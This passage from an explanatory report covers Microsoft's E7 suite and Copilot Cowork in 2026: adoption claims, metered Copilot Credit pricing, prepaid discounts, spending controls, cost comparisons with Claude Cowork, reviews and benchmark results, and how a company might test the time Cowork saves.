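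The count is still useful to a security team, since an abandoned agent may keep its access to company files. But an experiment that someone built in ten minutes counts as much as an agent that serves the whole company. The count also leaves out any agents that Agent 365 failed to find, and it does not measure whether the agents' answers were correct.

The registry grew from nearly 40 million agents across all customers in July to more than 50 million in October. Companies are therefore creating or discovering agents quickly, but these totals don't measure how many of the agents do useful work.

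### How many companies have bought it?

On 29 July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that hundreds of large customers had bought "millions of seats" (single-user subscriptions) in E7's first two months. The biggest customer was EY, the accounting and consulting firm, which deployed E7 to 400,000 employees.

By the next results, on 28 October, the number of customers had risen to thousands, including BlackRock, Zeiss and the health department of New South Wales. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, again said there were "millions" of seats. Because Microsoft used the same word both times, outsiders can't tell how fast the total grew over the summer.

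E7 is still a small part of Microsoft's office business. Microsoft had 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in October (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*), so five million E7 seats would be about 1% of the total. EY alone would account for 8% of those five million, so a few very large contracts may make up much of E7's sales.

Hood said that E7, E5 and Copilot had raised average revenue per user. But she reported weaker sales of E3, the cheaper office subscription, and of products sold separately, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). She blamed how Microsoft had handled sales, and said it was still balancing its older sales routines with those for E7, Copilot and usage-based products. She did not say that E7 had taken sales from the cheaper plans. These figures don't measure how many E7 users regularly use Agent 365 or the Entra Suite.

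### Should a company buy it?

The day after Microsoft announced E7, Kirkpatrick and Montenegro (2026), of the firm Futurum, gave the main arguments for it in *Can Microsoft's Frontier Suite Deliver AI Excellence at Scale?* A company gets its AI, security and agent management from one supplier, and the parts should work together. This matters to buyers who worry about data leaks, as 79.3% of chief information officers did in an earlier Futurum survey. A fixed price per user also makes the budget easier to predict.

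The budget argument weakened in June, when Microsoft began billing Cowork separately by usage. A company can still predict its E7 bill, but it can't predict its total Copilot spending unless it sets a limit or leaves Cowork off.

Kirkpatrick and Montenegro also saw drawbacks. A company that puts everything on Microsoft's system may find it hard to leave, and it pays the same for someone who uses Copilot once a month as for someone who uses it ten times a day. In another Futurum survey, only 20% of business software buyers preferred to pay per user in future, while 30% preferred to pay based on use. That seems to conflict with Spataro's claim about what customers want, although he was speaking about Microsoft's own customers. Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies, including some it writes about.

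Miller is more sceptical and advises most organisations to wait, or to start with IT staff and people who already use AI heavily. He doubts the value of the Entra Suite, which has attracted little interest from his firm's customers since 2024. He also recommends having a plan for using E7 before accepting a discount for buying early.

Shelton, who works for the same firm, thinks a small deployment will be hard to keep small. Once one person on a team has an agent that prepares customer briefings, colleagues will want it too. The company may then have to pay more for people such as repair technicians, who usually have cheaper subscriptions. Microsoft had no version of E7 for them in June, so a technician who works with Copilot all day needs the full $30 licence. Shelton advises companies on Microsoft contracts, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they are complicated, but the separate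 charges he warned about are real.

A multi-year agreement with Microsoft fixes the price of each seat, but not the charges that Microsoft may add for new features during the term. Shelton therefore advises buyers to examine carefully any discount that makes it difficult to change course.

For the company that already has E5 and Copilot, the risk is modest because E7 adds only $9. The company with only E5 has more reason to follow Miller's advice. It could move 200 heavy AI users to E7 for a year, at a cost of $93,600, and see whether they use Copilot and whether the IT department uses Agent 365 before it commits $2.34 million for everyone.

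## What does it cost to use Copilot Cowork?

A company pays for Copilot Cowork in two parts. Every user needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, which costs $30 a month on its own and is also included in E7. Microsoft also charges for each task in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. Microsoft currently estimates that a simple task costs at least $1 and a demanding one more than $7. One outside tester spent over $20 on a single request.

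### From a fixed price to a meter

In March, Spataro defended fixed per-user prices to Kahn, saying customers preferred them, but added that this "doesn't mean they always will." Three months later, Microsoft moved all Cowork use to metered billing.

Lamanna told Axios that Microsoft made the change because its tests had shown that it could not offer unlimited use. Some people ran hundreds of tasks a week. They were very productive, he said, "but the consequence is the costs can go very high".

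For example, someone who runs 200 simple tasks a week at $1 each would use $800 worth of work in four weeks at Microsoft's prices, compared with $30 for the licence. Microsoft's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the licence fee would cover this person's use only if those costs were below 4% of the prices.

Spataro may still have been right about what customers wanted. A fixed price suits buyers because the seller pays for heavy use, which is also why Microsoft could not keep it for Cowork. In a July report on Cowork, Berry warned that the separate charges bring "unpredictable financial risk", which the customer now bears.

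Microsoft began charging on 16 June. Organisations that had used Cowork during the preview paid nothing until 1 July, according to Microsoft.

In November, Spataro promised to keep moving features into the subscription, but he did not say whether they would include any use of Cowork.

### What the credits pay for

Microsoft calculates the price of a task from four inputs. In the customer-meeting example, they would be:

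- **Model use:** Claude or GPT reads the emails, plans the work and writes the documents.
- **Context retrieval:** Work IQ finds the relevant emails, files and meetings.
- **Tool calls:** Cowork creates files, sends the invitation and takes other actions.
- **Runtime:** Microsoft's cloud service keeps the task going until it finishes.

The length of a request is therefore a poor guide to its price. "Prepare Thursday's customer meeting" is four words long, but Cowork may have to read forty emails and produce three files to do it. A page of instructions for writing one short reply could cost much less.

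Microsoft does not charge extra when Copilot's ordinary chat uses Work IQ to find an email, but the same search adds to the price of a Cowork task, which includes context retrieval.

Credits belong to the whole organisation, and several other Microsoft services also use them, including agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio. A busy customer-service agent could use up a company's prepaid credits and leave none for Cowork.

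### Light, medium and heavy tasks

Microsoft divides Cowork tasks into three sizes to help customers plan. A light task uses a few sources, needs limited reasoning and produces no more than one output. A medium task draws on several sources and produces at least two outputs. A heavy task combines a lot of material, needs deep reasoning and produces many outputs. The customer meeting, with its briefing, analysis, slide deck and email, would be medium or heavy.

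Microsoft publishes a credit estimate for each size, and it changed these estimates in July. Redress Compliance, a firm that advises software buyers, recorded the June figures. Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026), a short note on Microsoft's revised guide, describes the main changes.

| Task size | Microsoft's June estimate | Microsoft's estimate since July |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 70 to 200 credits | At least 100 credits |
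| Medium | 400 to 600 credits | Between light and heavy |
| Heavy | Over 1,500 credits | Over 700 credits |

Other published figures disagree, partly because some writers still use the June numbers. Even those who use the newer numbers differ on medium tasks. Maestro Labs' *Microsoft Copilot Credits explained* gives a range of 300 to 700 credits, while HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork Pricing* gives 400 to 700. Both put light tasks at 100 to 300. The Maestro Labs range is more plausible because it leaves no gap between light and medium tasks, but the difference is only a dollar per task.

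The price of a credit stayed the same when the threshold for heavy tasks fell, so the tasks did not become cheaper. A task that used 1,000 credits fell between medium and heavy in June and has counted as heavy since July. A company that budgets $7 for every heavy task could underestimate its costs, because $7 is now the minimum and there is no maximum.

Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) calls these figures "rough planning estimates". They can help set a first budget, but they are not price limits.

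### What would one employee cost?

Suppose an employee gives Cowork four light tasks and two medium tasks a month, plus a heavy task every other month. Using typical figures from the June estimates, this comes to 2,290 credits a month, or $22.90. With the $30 licence, the company pays $52.90 a month for the employee's use of Copilot.

The table recalculates the example with the newer ranges, using Maestro Labs' figures for the boundary between light and medium.

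| Task size | Tasks per month | Credits each (June) | Monthly credits (June) | Credits each (since July) | Monthly credits (since July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 135 | 540 | 100 to 300 | 400 to 1,200 |
| Medium | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 to 700 | 600 to 1,400 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 1,500 | 750 | 700 or more | 350 or more |
| Total | 6.5 | | 2,290 | | 1,350 to 2,950 or more |

The corrected cost is $13.50 to $29.50 a month, or higher if the heavy task uses much more than 700 credits. The original $22.90 is still a reasonable middle estimate. *How Much Will Microsoft Copilot Cowork Actually Cost?* (Penn, 2026) builds a calculator from Microsoft's planning spreadsheet, with 100, 500 and 1,200 credits for the three task sizes. With those figures, the same month would cost $20.

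This employee gives Cowork fewer than two tasks a week, however. Someone who gave it one medium task on each of 21 working days a month would use about 10,500 credits, or $105.

Individual tasks can also cost far more than the estimates suggest. CIAOPS's *Comparing LLMs in Copilot services* (2026) describes an August test of the same prompt on several Claude models. The cheapest run, with Opus 5, used 2,240 credits ($22.40), and the most expensive, with a preview of Fable 5, used 3,387 ($33.87). A single request therefore cost about as much as the whole month in the example.

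Sonnet 5 used 2,509 credits in this test, more than Opus 5, although Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more if it needs more steps or writes more text. CIAOPS also ranked Opus 5 first for quality, but the test used only one prompt, and another AI model, Grok, judged the results.

In an earlier test, futurework.blog's *Same prompt, different models* (2026) named Sonnet 5 "the efficiency champion" and called GPT-5.5 "the expensive lesson". The two tests used different prompts, so a company should not assume that one model will be cheapest for all its work.

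### Could the meter cost more than the licences?

Microsoft gave an example of heavy use at its Ignite conference in November. Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business, showed how he had used Copilot to prepare a keynote speech. Copilot researched the topics, outlined the talk, made a slide deck and a spreadsheet, and coded a 3D demonstration. Althoff also set up an Autopilot agent to keep the material current. The work took him two hours and used about 10,000 credits, or $100.

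In *Meter Made*, Shelton (2026) considers an organisation with 6,000 Copilot users. If one in ten did $100 worth of such work every week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for all 6,000 licences.

Few employees prepare a conference keynote every week, and Althoff's total included software and an Autopilot agent as well as office documents. Shelton's calculation still shows how a small group of users can account for most of the bill. A company should budget for its heaviest users separately instead of multiplying an average by the number of employees.

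The same $100 could also be good value. If Althoff's staff would otherwise have spent a day on the research and slides, Microsoft saved money. But the usage report would show the same number of credits if an employee had wasted $100 on a report that nobody needed.

Lamanna expects the cost of a task to fall as models get cheaper, as Cowork gets better at matching models to tasks, and as it searches and uses tools more efficiently. But according to Shelton, the research firm Gartner forecasts that for agents in general, the cost of running models for each workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as tokens get cheaper. The forecasts differ mainly on how much more work each task will involve. Cheaper models won't reduce the bill if employees give Cowork longer tasks and run several subagents at once.

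Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, said at the same conference that technology and finance chiefs often complained about their spending on tokens. He said that at the prices of the most advanced models, "the math just isn't sustainable". He offered cheaper Microsoft models as the answer, but the company has not yet announced the release of Cowork 1, the model it promised for Cowork.

### Apps cost money after Cowork builds them

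Most Cowork charges end when the task does, but an app has a monthly cost for as long as people use it. Microsoft estimates that building a simple app takes 250 to 450 credits, and a complex one 700 to 1,350 or more. So even a fairly complex app may cost less than $15 to build.

Hosting a small app for a few people takes another 10 to 50 credits a month. An app for a whole department takes 300 to 500 credits a month, and one that serves a large part of the company takes 3,000 to 5,000. Running a department's app for a year costs $36 to $60, several times what it probably cost to build. AI features in an app use additional credits.

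These sums are small for one app, but they could add up in a company where employees create hundreds and forget to delete them. Companies that already have Microsoft's Power Apps Premium licences pay nothing extra for hosting within certain limits.

### Is it worth paying in advance?

A company can pay for its credits at the end of each month or buy a year's supply in advance through Microsoft's Copilot Credit Pre-Purchase Plan (P3). The plan's discount depends on the size of the purchase.

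| Credits bought for the year | Price without discount | Discount | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $3,000 | 5% | $2,850 |
| 3,000,000 | $30,000 | 7% | $27,900 |
| 30,000,000 | $300,000 | 10% | $270,000 |
| 300,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 20% | $2,400,000 |

Unused credits expire at the end of the year, so with the 5% discount, the company saves money only if it uses more than 95% of what it bought. Eleven people who each used the example's 2,290 credits a month would use slightly more than 300,000 in a year. If two of them stopped using Cowork in the spring, paying monthly would probably have cost the company less.

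The largest discount is safer, because the company saves money once it uses more than 80% of its credits. But the company would need about 11,000 people at the example's level of use, and it is hard to commit $2.4 million to a product that has been on sale for less than six months. Most companies should pay monthly until they have a few months of their own usage figures.

Monthly capacity packs may be a better deal for smaller companies. Maestro Labs lists them at $200 for 25,000 credits. That is 20% less per credit than paying by use, equal to the best P3 discount, although Maestro Labs describes the rates as almost the same. A pack costs no more than paying by use if a company uses at least 20,000 credits every month, about as much as nine people in the example. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* confirms that companies can use Cowork with packs they have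 already bought. The system uses these credits first, then P3 credits, then pay-as-you-go.

Some large companies have also promised to spend a certain amount on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and both P3 and pay-as-you-go purchases count towards that amount. This doesn't make credits cheaper, but a company that is behind on its Azure spending may prefer to spend the money on Cowork.

### How a company can limit the bill

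When administrators turn on usage-based billing, they create a spending policy for the whole organisation. They can limit monthly spending in total and per user, or leave it unlimited. They can then add policies for particular groups, for example to give the sales team a larger budget and charge it to the sales department.

Group and user limits both apply, which may confuse employees. Suppose a team of 50 has a limit of 3,000 credits per person and 100,000 for the group. The individual limits add up to 150,000 credits, so the team can run out while some members still appear to have credits left.

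Anyone who reaches a limit loses access to the metered services until the first of the next month, unless an administrator raises the limit. Employees can request more credits from inside Cowork. A company with strict limits needs someone to watch for these requests, because some employees will need a quick reply, such as an account manager with a customer meeting the next morning.

Administrators can also choose to receive an email when spending reaches a certain level, then weekly emails after that. Weekly emails are slow if a few people are running expensive tasks every day. A spending limit for each user gives better protection, and Microsoft recommends one but does not require it.

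Spataro wrote that spending limits in Cowork mean "no runaway spend and no surprises when the bill arrives", but this is true only for a company that has set a sensible limit. A company that picked the unlimited option can still get an unexpectedly large bill.

Since 1 December, new licences for Copilot Business, the version for smaller organisations, have come with usage-based billing turned on when customers buy them through Microsoft's resellers. An administrator no longer has to turn it on, so these customers need to check their settings sooner. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026), from a research site with no link to Microsoft's Frontier program, describes the change. Digital Matters' *Copilot Credits Turn On by Default for New Copilot Business Licenses* (2026) advised nonprofits to choose their settings before 1 December.

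### Checking the price of a task

Users can type /cost in a Cowork conversation to see roughly how many credits the task has used. The command also shows their use for the month and their remaining credits. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork shows task credit use before limits bite* notes that the result is an estimate, not a billing record, so finance departments should use the figures in the admin centre.

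The command measures work that Cowork has already done, so it can show the account manager what last week's meeting cost but can't price next week's. futurework.blog's *New in Cowork* (2026) recommends going back through old conversations to see what they cost. After ten or twenty tasks, a team should have a better idea of its costs than it could get from Microsoft's general estimates.

The team may also find that some jobs aren't worth the cost of running them in Cowork. If a weekly summary costs $2 there and the ordinary chat can write one nearly as good, the company can save about $100 per person a year by using the chat instead.

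### Is Copilot Cowork cheaper than Claude Cowork?

Microsoft said in June that Copilot Cowork was on average 30–40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork with a Microsoft 365 connector. The figure comes from a test by Microsoft's own staff, who completed 125 runs across the two products using 12 prompts that involved work data. Both products used Claude Opus 4.8.

Microsoft took the costs for Copilot Cowork from its internal logs. For Claude Cowork, it used the public per-token rates that Anthropic charges developers to use Claude through its API. This method is fair for a company that pays Anthropic by use, but less suitable for someone with a fixed-price Claude plan, who pays nothing extra for a task within the plan's limits.

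The choice of tasks also helped Microsoft. Copilot Cowork should do well at finding emails and files in Microsoft 365, because Microsoft designed Work IQ for that job. The result is weak evidence about companies that keep their files in Google Drive. There were only 12 prompts, so a few that suited Work IQ could have changed the average considerably.

The comparison covers the cost of running prompts but not the Copilot licence. In the monthly example, $22.90 of work in Copilot Cowork would cost about $33 to $38 in Claude Cowork if Microsoft's percentages are right. The saving is $10 to $15, less than the $30 licence. A company that bought Copilot only for Cowork would need $45 to $70 of Copilot Cowork use per person each month before the saving covered the licence, though any subscription fee for Claude would lower that figure. A company that already has Copilot for other reasons can ignore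 the licence.

Microsoft's *The New Benchmark for AI Progress* (2026) repeated the claim in July, based on the same June tests. Microsoft has since added newer Claude models to Cowork, so even careful tests from June may not reflect the difference in December.

### The GigaOm figures

In November, Microsoft made a much larger claim about Copilot as a whole. Spataro cited a recent report by the research firm GigaOm, which compared the tools "for comparable quality".

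| Type of user | Copilot compared with Claude | Copilot compared with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday user | 84% cheaper | 63% cheaper |
| Advanced user | 68% cheaper | 35% cheaper |

Spataro did not explain how GigaOm measured quality, what an everyday user does, or which Claude and ChatGPT plans it priced. He also did not name a sponsor. *Copilot ist laut Microsoft billiger als Claude und ChatGPT* (Seyfferth, 2026) describes the report as Microsoft's own study, which suggests Microsoft commissioned it, although Spataro's post does not confirm this. Either way, Microsoft publicised these figures because they help it sell Copilot.

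If an everyday user needs only the $30 Copilot licence, an 84% saving means the same work would cost about $188 a month with Claude, and a 63% saving means it would cost about $81 with ChatGPT. The Claude figure seems high for someone who mostly drafts emails and summarises documents, unless the report assumed heavy use or per-token pricing.

Copilot's advantage is smaller for advanced users, who are more likely to need metered tools such as Cowork. This fits Microsoft's pricing, in which the licence covers everyday work and harder tasks incur extra charges. The GigaOm figures are therefore stronger evidence for the fixed-price part of Copilot than for Cowork, and should not replace the 30–40% figure as an estimate of Cowork's own advantage.

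### A critic's opposite estimate

Redress Compliance's *What Microsoft Copilot Cowork really costs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, estimating that a year of work for an organisation with 200 users would cost about $271,000 in Copilot Credits, compared with $21,000 to $35,000 for buying Claude directly. It attributes the difference to everything Microsoft adds around the model.

Redress Compliance advertises that it works only for buyers, and it makes money by helping them negotiate with software companies. It has an interest in making Microsoft's prices look high, and Microsoft has the opposite interest.

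Its example, at about $113 per user per month, also assumes much heavier use than the one above. The example dates from June, when Microsoft's guide put heavy tasks at over 1,500 credits, and the firm advised customers to plan for the high end of that range.

Microsoft and Redress Compliance both priced Claude at Anthropic's token rates, so those rates can't explain why they disagree. If Microsoft's percentages applied to this organisation, the work that costs $271,000 in credits would cost $387,000 to $452,000 in Claude Cowork, at least eleven times Redress Compliance's estimate. The two must have assumed very different amounts of work by the model. An agent may read the same material several times, call tools and correct its mistakes, all of which uses tokens. An estimate that counts only the tokens in the request and the finished document would leave out most of the total.

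A test by Glean, another interested party, suggests that Redress Compliance's figure for Claude is too low. Glean sells a competing assistant and ran more than 180 office tasks in Claude Cowork with Sonnet 5. Its *Right-sizing intelligence* reports an average cost of $2.98 per task. At that price, $21,000 to $35,000 would pay for only 35 to 59 tasks per user in a year, or about one a week at most. Glean wanted Claude Cowork to look expensive, since it reported saving 81% with its own product. But even at half Glean's figure, the same money would pay for little of the heavy use in Redress Compliance's example.

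Microsoft's 30–40% claim is better documented because Microsoft ran the same prompts in both products and explained how it calculated the costs. A company that already has access to both can test the claim by running twenty of its own tasks in each and comparing the charges. The comparison should also include the time employees spend correcting the results, since an extra half hour of someone's time can easily cost more than the credits saved.

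## Who uses Copilot Cowork, and how well does it work?

Nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies were using Copilot Cowork by November 2026, according to Microsoft, which has not said how many people use it. Independent evidence of how well it works is limited to a few hands-on reviews, informal comparisons, and tests of the models it can run on. In one of those model tests, the best model solved about two-thirds of workplace tasks on a single try, but only half of them on all three of three tries.

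### How many people could use it?

Every business user of Cowork needs a paid Copilot licence, so the number of licences is an upper limit on the number of business users. Microsoft first published that number on 28 January 2026. It had sold 15 million licences, equal to about 3% of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers (Foley, 2026). The count excluded consumer subscriptions and the much larger group of employees who use Copilot Chat without a paid licence.

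The total passed 20 million before the summer, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it*. On 29 July, Microsoft told investors that the total had passed 30 million. That was still less than 7% of the Microsoft 365 customer base, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Share of commercial Microsoft 365 seats |
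|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 15 million | 3.3% |
| Before July | More than 20 million | Just under 4.5% |
| 29 July | More than 30 million | Under 7% |
| 28 October | No new total | Not known |

The number of seats doubled in six months, partly because of very large contracts. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and HSBC committed to 200,000 seats. In October, Volkswagen announced plans to provide it to more than 330,000 employees. An employer that buys Copilot for everyone will include many people who never asked for it, so the number of seats can grow much faster than actual use.

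### How many licence holders use Copilot?

Digital Trends cites surveys of companies in which only 20% to 30% of people with a Copilot licence used it in a given week. With 20 million seats, that would be 4 to 6 million people. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* describes leaked internal figures that also showed little regular use. It quotes a memo from Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, telling his staff of about 11,000 that the product must "earn the right to exist".

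The same month, Nadella told investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams. Microsoft did not explain how it calculates the average, but the two accounts could both be accurate if it includes only people who use the product. If 25 out of 100 licence holders used Copilot all day and the other 75 never opened it, engagement per active user would be very high, while weekly use would still be 25%.

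Use has probably risen since those surveys. In October, Nadella said daily users of Copilot had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*. But as Millward noted, Microsoft gave no new user numbers, which makes the growth rates hard to interpret.

None of these figures separates Cowork from the rest of Copilot, and neither does research on how people use Copilot. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Copilot Chat logs, estimates that 82% to 89% of Chat use is for work. It includes requests to Chat, such as summarising an email, but not larger tasks given to Cowork, such as the work around a customer meeting.

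### What counts as "using" Cowork?

When Cowork became generally available in June, Microsoft said that more than half of the Fortune 500 was using it. By 17 November the share was nearly 80%. Microsoft did not define "using" in either announcement.

In July, Nadella defined "high usage" of Copilot as monthly active use above 80% across a customer's users. Microsoft's claim about Cowork is less precise. A company might count because it has thousands of regular users or because one person in the IT department tried it once. Nearly 80% of the list is almost 400 companies, so under the loosest definition the claim would be true with only 400 users. The November wording, "Since general availability", could also include companies that tried Cowork in the summer and stopped.

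A better reason to take the increase seriously is that companies now have to pay for Cowork. It was free during the preview, when the June figure was collected. In late July, Nadella said thousands of customers were already paying for Cowork and actively using it. The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% over the following quarter, although some may have spent their credits on other metered services. Millward reports that Hood expects office workers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers did.

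A product can be used at many companies but by few of their employees. *AI in the Enterprise* put the reach of Copilot itself at nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 in May, when well under a tenth of Microsoft 365 seats had a paid Copilot licence. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check*, which draws on conversations with dozens of technology and data chiefs, found early in 2026 that most large organisations were piloting Copilot in selected parts of the business.

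Futurum Group asked in *Will MS Copilot Cowork Enable Real Enterprise AI Collaboration?* how many organisations that tested Cowork in the Frontier program would put it into regular use by the end of 2026. The Fortune 500 figures don't show this, because they don't distinguish pilots from full deployments.

Microsoft says more than 5,000 people at the drug company Lilly use Cowork each month. This number is more useful because it counts people, and it shows that use in one large company has gone well beyond a small pilot. It doesn't show how often they use it, since someone who ran a single task in the month would normally count the same as someone who ran fifty.

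### What reviewers found

Most published reviews of Cowork come from people who specialise in Microsoft's products, and few of them count failures.

A blogger at futurework.blog used Cowork heavily for several weeks during the preview, both for everyday emails and summaries and to prepare training sessions. For a session, Cowork researched the topic, drafted the slides, made sample files and messages for a demonstration, and wrote a presenter's script. The blogger called the first drafts "clearly good" but "never final", and reported saving time every day.

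The review includes no timings and no session prepared another way for comparison. Training material is also a favourable case, because the presenter knows the subject and will go through every slide before presenting, and so is likely to catch mistakes. An account manager who asks for an analysis of unfamiliar usage data is less likely to notice a wrong figure.

*Episode 427* of the Microsoft Cloud IT Pro Podcast describes how the hosts' sessions crashed during an outage of Anthropic's service. A task can therefore fail even when Microsoft's cloud is working normally. The risk is smaller now that users can switch to an OpenAI model, but a task that stops halfway may still leave someone without a briefing on the morning of a meeting.

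The hosts also had trouble with documents under rights protection, which limits who can open or copy a file. Microsoft's *Application card* lists such files among those Cowork can't read. A legal or finance department that protects most of its documents may get much less from Cowork than a sales team.

HubSite 365's *Copilot vs Claude vs OpenClaw* summarises a recorded comparison in which a presenter named Moore tried Copilot Cowork, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, another AI agent. Copilot Cowork did best on tasks that depended on a company's emails, calendars and chats, and its results often needed less editing. Claude Cowork did well with files on the user's own computer. This is plausible because each product did best with the data it could reach most easily. But the summary doesn't give the number of trials, and one presenter's view of how much editing a document needs is weak evidence.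 Nopanen's browser tests and the CIAOPS comparison of models also had very few runs.

In March, Gartner's analysts wrote that Copilot Cowork could not work with local files or programs and lacked built-in links to other companies' software, according to longform.social's *M365 Copilot gets its own version of Claude Cowork* (2026). Plugins and browser use have since fixed much of this. The same article quotes J.P. Gownder of Forrester, who doubted that Cowork would work at all, given Copilot's record. Business leaders had told Gownder that Copilot consistently did worse than ChatGPT, even though both used OpenAI's models.

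### What tests of the models can show

*Navalia* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, describes some of the tests researchers have built for this kind of agent. For APEX-Agents, investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers designed long tasks that involve several programs. Workspace-Bench tests whether an agent can find information across a large and varied collection of files, keep track of their versions, and combine what it finds into a report. Cowork faces a similar problem in the customer-meeting task, where it has to tell the current spreadsheet from several old ones.

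*CoworkerBench* (2026) is a newer test in which the agent works with simulated coworkers, each played by a language model with its own role, authority and goals. It has 100 tasks and 482 coworkers. The tasks include 566 graded checks, each for one thing the agent must do or must not do. People reviewed the tasks at four stages to see whether they were realistic and fair, and in the last stage 54 professionals worked through the agent's workdays themselves.

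The researchers tested eleven models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran every task three times. The best agent used GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

| How often the best agent solved a task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| On a single run | 68.2% |
| At least once in three runs | 84.0% |
| All three times | 50.0% |

The agent thus failed 16% of the tasks on every run, solved 34% on some runs but not others, and solved 50% on all three runs. If it had had a 68.2% chance of success on every task in each run, it would have solved only about 32% of the tasks all three times, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

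This matters for anyone who schedules Cowork to write the same report every Monday. A task that works for two weeks and goes wrong in the third is more dangerous than one that always fails and is soon abandoned, because the user may have stopped checking by then. Running new tasks several times before scheduling them should reveal some of the unreliable ones.

*CoworkerBench* also found that more reasoning improved agents' ability to act more than their ability to hold back, and that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of whether it would keep information confidential. For a customer meeting, a higher effort setting might therefore improve Cowork's analysis without making it much more careful to leave internal pricing out of the email.

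*CoworkerBench* is relevant to Cowork users because they have been able to choose GPT-6.2 Astra since November. But it can't establish Cowork's own success rate, because it did not test Cowork's harness, its search through Work IQ, its skills or its approval dialogs. These could raise the score, for example if the user stops a bad email before it goes out, or lower it if Work IQ finds the wrong file. The complaints Gownder heard about Copilot show that a product can disappoint people who like the same model elsewhere. Cowork also defaults to Medium effort, not Max.

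### Microsoft's own evidence

Microsoft has run tests that would answer many of these questions. According to the *Application card*, Microsoft measures whether Cowork finishes tasks with several steps, whether the result matches what the user wanted, and whether actions have the right recipients, dates and file names. It counts skipped steps, unsupported claims and half-finished tasks as poor results. Another AI model scores Cowork on several of these measures. Microsoft publishes the method but no scores, so customers can't tell how often Cowork gets details such as recipients right.

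According to the card, Microsoft has optimised Cowork for English, so customers who work in other languages may get worse results. Microsoft's June comparison with Claude Cowork measured only cost.

Microsoft mostly offers customer stories. In June, it described a team that used Cowork to compare nearly 4,000 files from two versions of a product, which "would have taken weeks" by hand. It also described a sales manager who got a ranked list of deals at risk, with the stalled follow-up on each, and finished a week's review in a morning. Microsoft named neither company. In its November announcement, it named AMD, BlackRock, Blackstone, Chevron and Lilly as customers but gave no results for any of them. Capital Group, one of the first testers, reported seeing value in planning, scheduling and preparing documents, but this is too general to check.

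The stories are believable as examples of what Cowork can do, because comparing thousands of files is tedious for people and suits software well. But Microsoft chose these stories because they went well, and outsiders can't see how many other teams tried something similar and gave up. It is also unclear how anyone checked the 4,000 comparisons. If the team looked at only a few dozen, it still saved time, but the accuracy of the results is mostly unknown.

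Microsoft said in November that Cowork had one of the highest satisfaction scores of any Copilot product, and that engagement was approaching that of Teams and Outlook. It gave neither the score nor the question that users answered. The satisfaction comparison is only with other Copilot products, whose combined scores had doubled in the nine months to July and so probably started low. Regular users are also the people who found Cowork useful enough to continue, so their answers are weak evidence of how well it worked for colleagues who tried it and stopped.

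Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) adds Copilot usage data to the customer examples. This data can show that people are giving Copilot longer or more varied jobs, but not whether Copilot did those jobs correctly.

### Does it save time?

The most specific figure for time saved comes from an NHS trial of Copilot rather than Cowork. Nadella told investors in July that the trial had saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, but he did not explain how it measured the saving. The figure shouldn't be applied to Cowork, because summarising a meeting in Copilot is too different from delegating an hour of work to an agent.

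The Cowork feature that Microsoft began testing in November estimates how long a person would have needed to do the work Cowork did. Even if the estimate is right, it isn't the time the employee saved, because the employee still has to write the request, answer questions, check the results and fix them. Cowork may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. If nobody would have spent weeks comparing 4,000 files, Cowork's comparison may be valuable, but it didn't save anyone weeks of work.

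In an invented example, the account manager needs 90 minutes to prepare a customer meeting by hand. With Cowork, the request takes 5 minutes, questions and approvals take another 5, checking the files takes 30 and corrections take 15. The total is 55 minutes, a saving of 35. If one attempt in four is unusable, and the account manager spends 20 minutes on it before starting again by hand, the average rises to about 69 minutes and the saving falls to 21. A tool that counted 90 minutes saved for every meeting would overstate the benefit more than four times. Microsoft's stories leave out both the time for checking and the time lost to failed attempts.

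### What a convincing test would need

A company could test how well Cowork works with a fairly simple experiment. Forty account managers could each include their next ten customer meetings, and a random draw would decide which 200 of the 400 they prepare for with Cowork. The draw is important because the managers would probably use Cowork for the easy meetings if they could choose. For the other 200, they would use ordinary Copilot rather than no AI, since everyone with access to Cowork already has Copilot.

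The company should count the minutes of attention an employee gives the task, from the first line of the request until the documents are ready to use, including failed attempts. It should record the total wait separately, because the employee can do other work while Cowork is running. Someone who doesn't know which method produced each briefing should then check its facts against the original emails and spreadsheets. Otherwise Cowork could appear to save time only because people checked its work less carefully.

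Two hundred meetings in each group would probably be enough. If preparation times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 minutes, so a saving of 21 minutes would be clearly distinguishable from zero. A trial with five enthusiastic volunteers would not be enough, nor would a survey asking people how much time they think they saved.

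The company should also record which model and effort level Cowork used, and repeat part of the test after a major change. Microsoft added new models to Cowork several times between July and November, so results from even a careful summer test might already be too pessimistic, or might come from a combination of models that Auto no longer chooses.

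## Did Anthropic's tools sink software shares, and did Copilot Cowork help?

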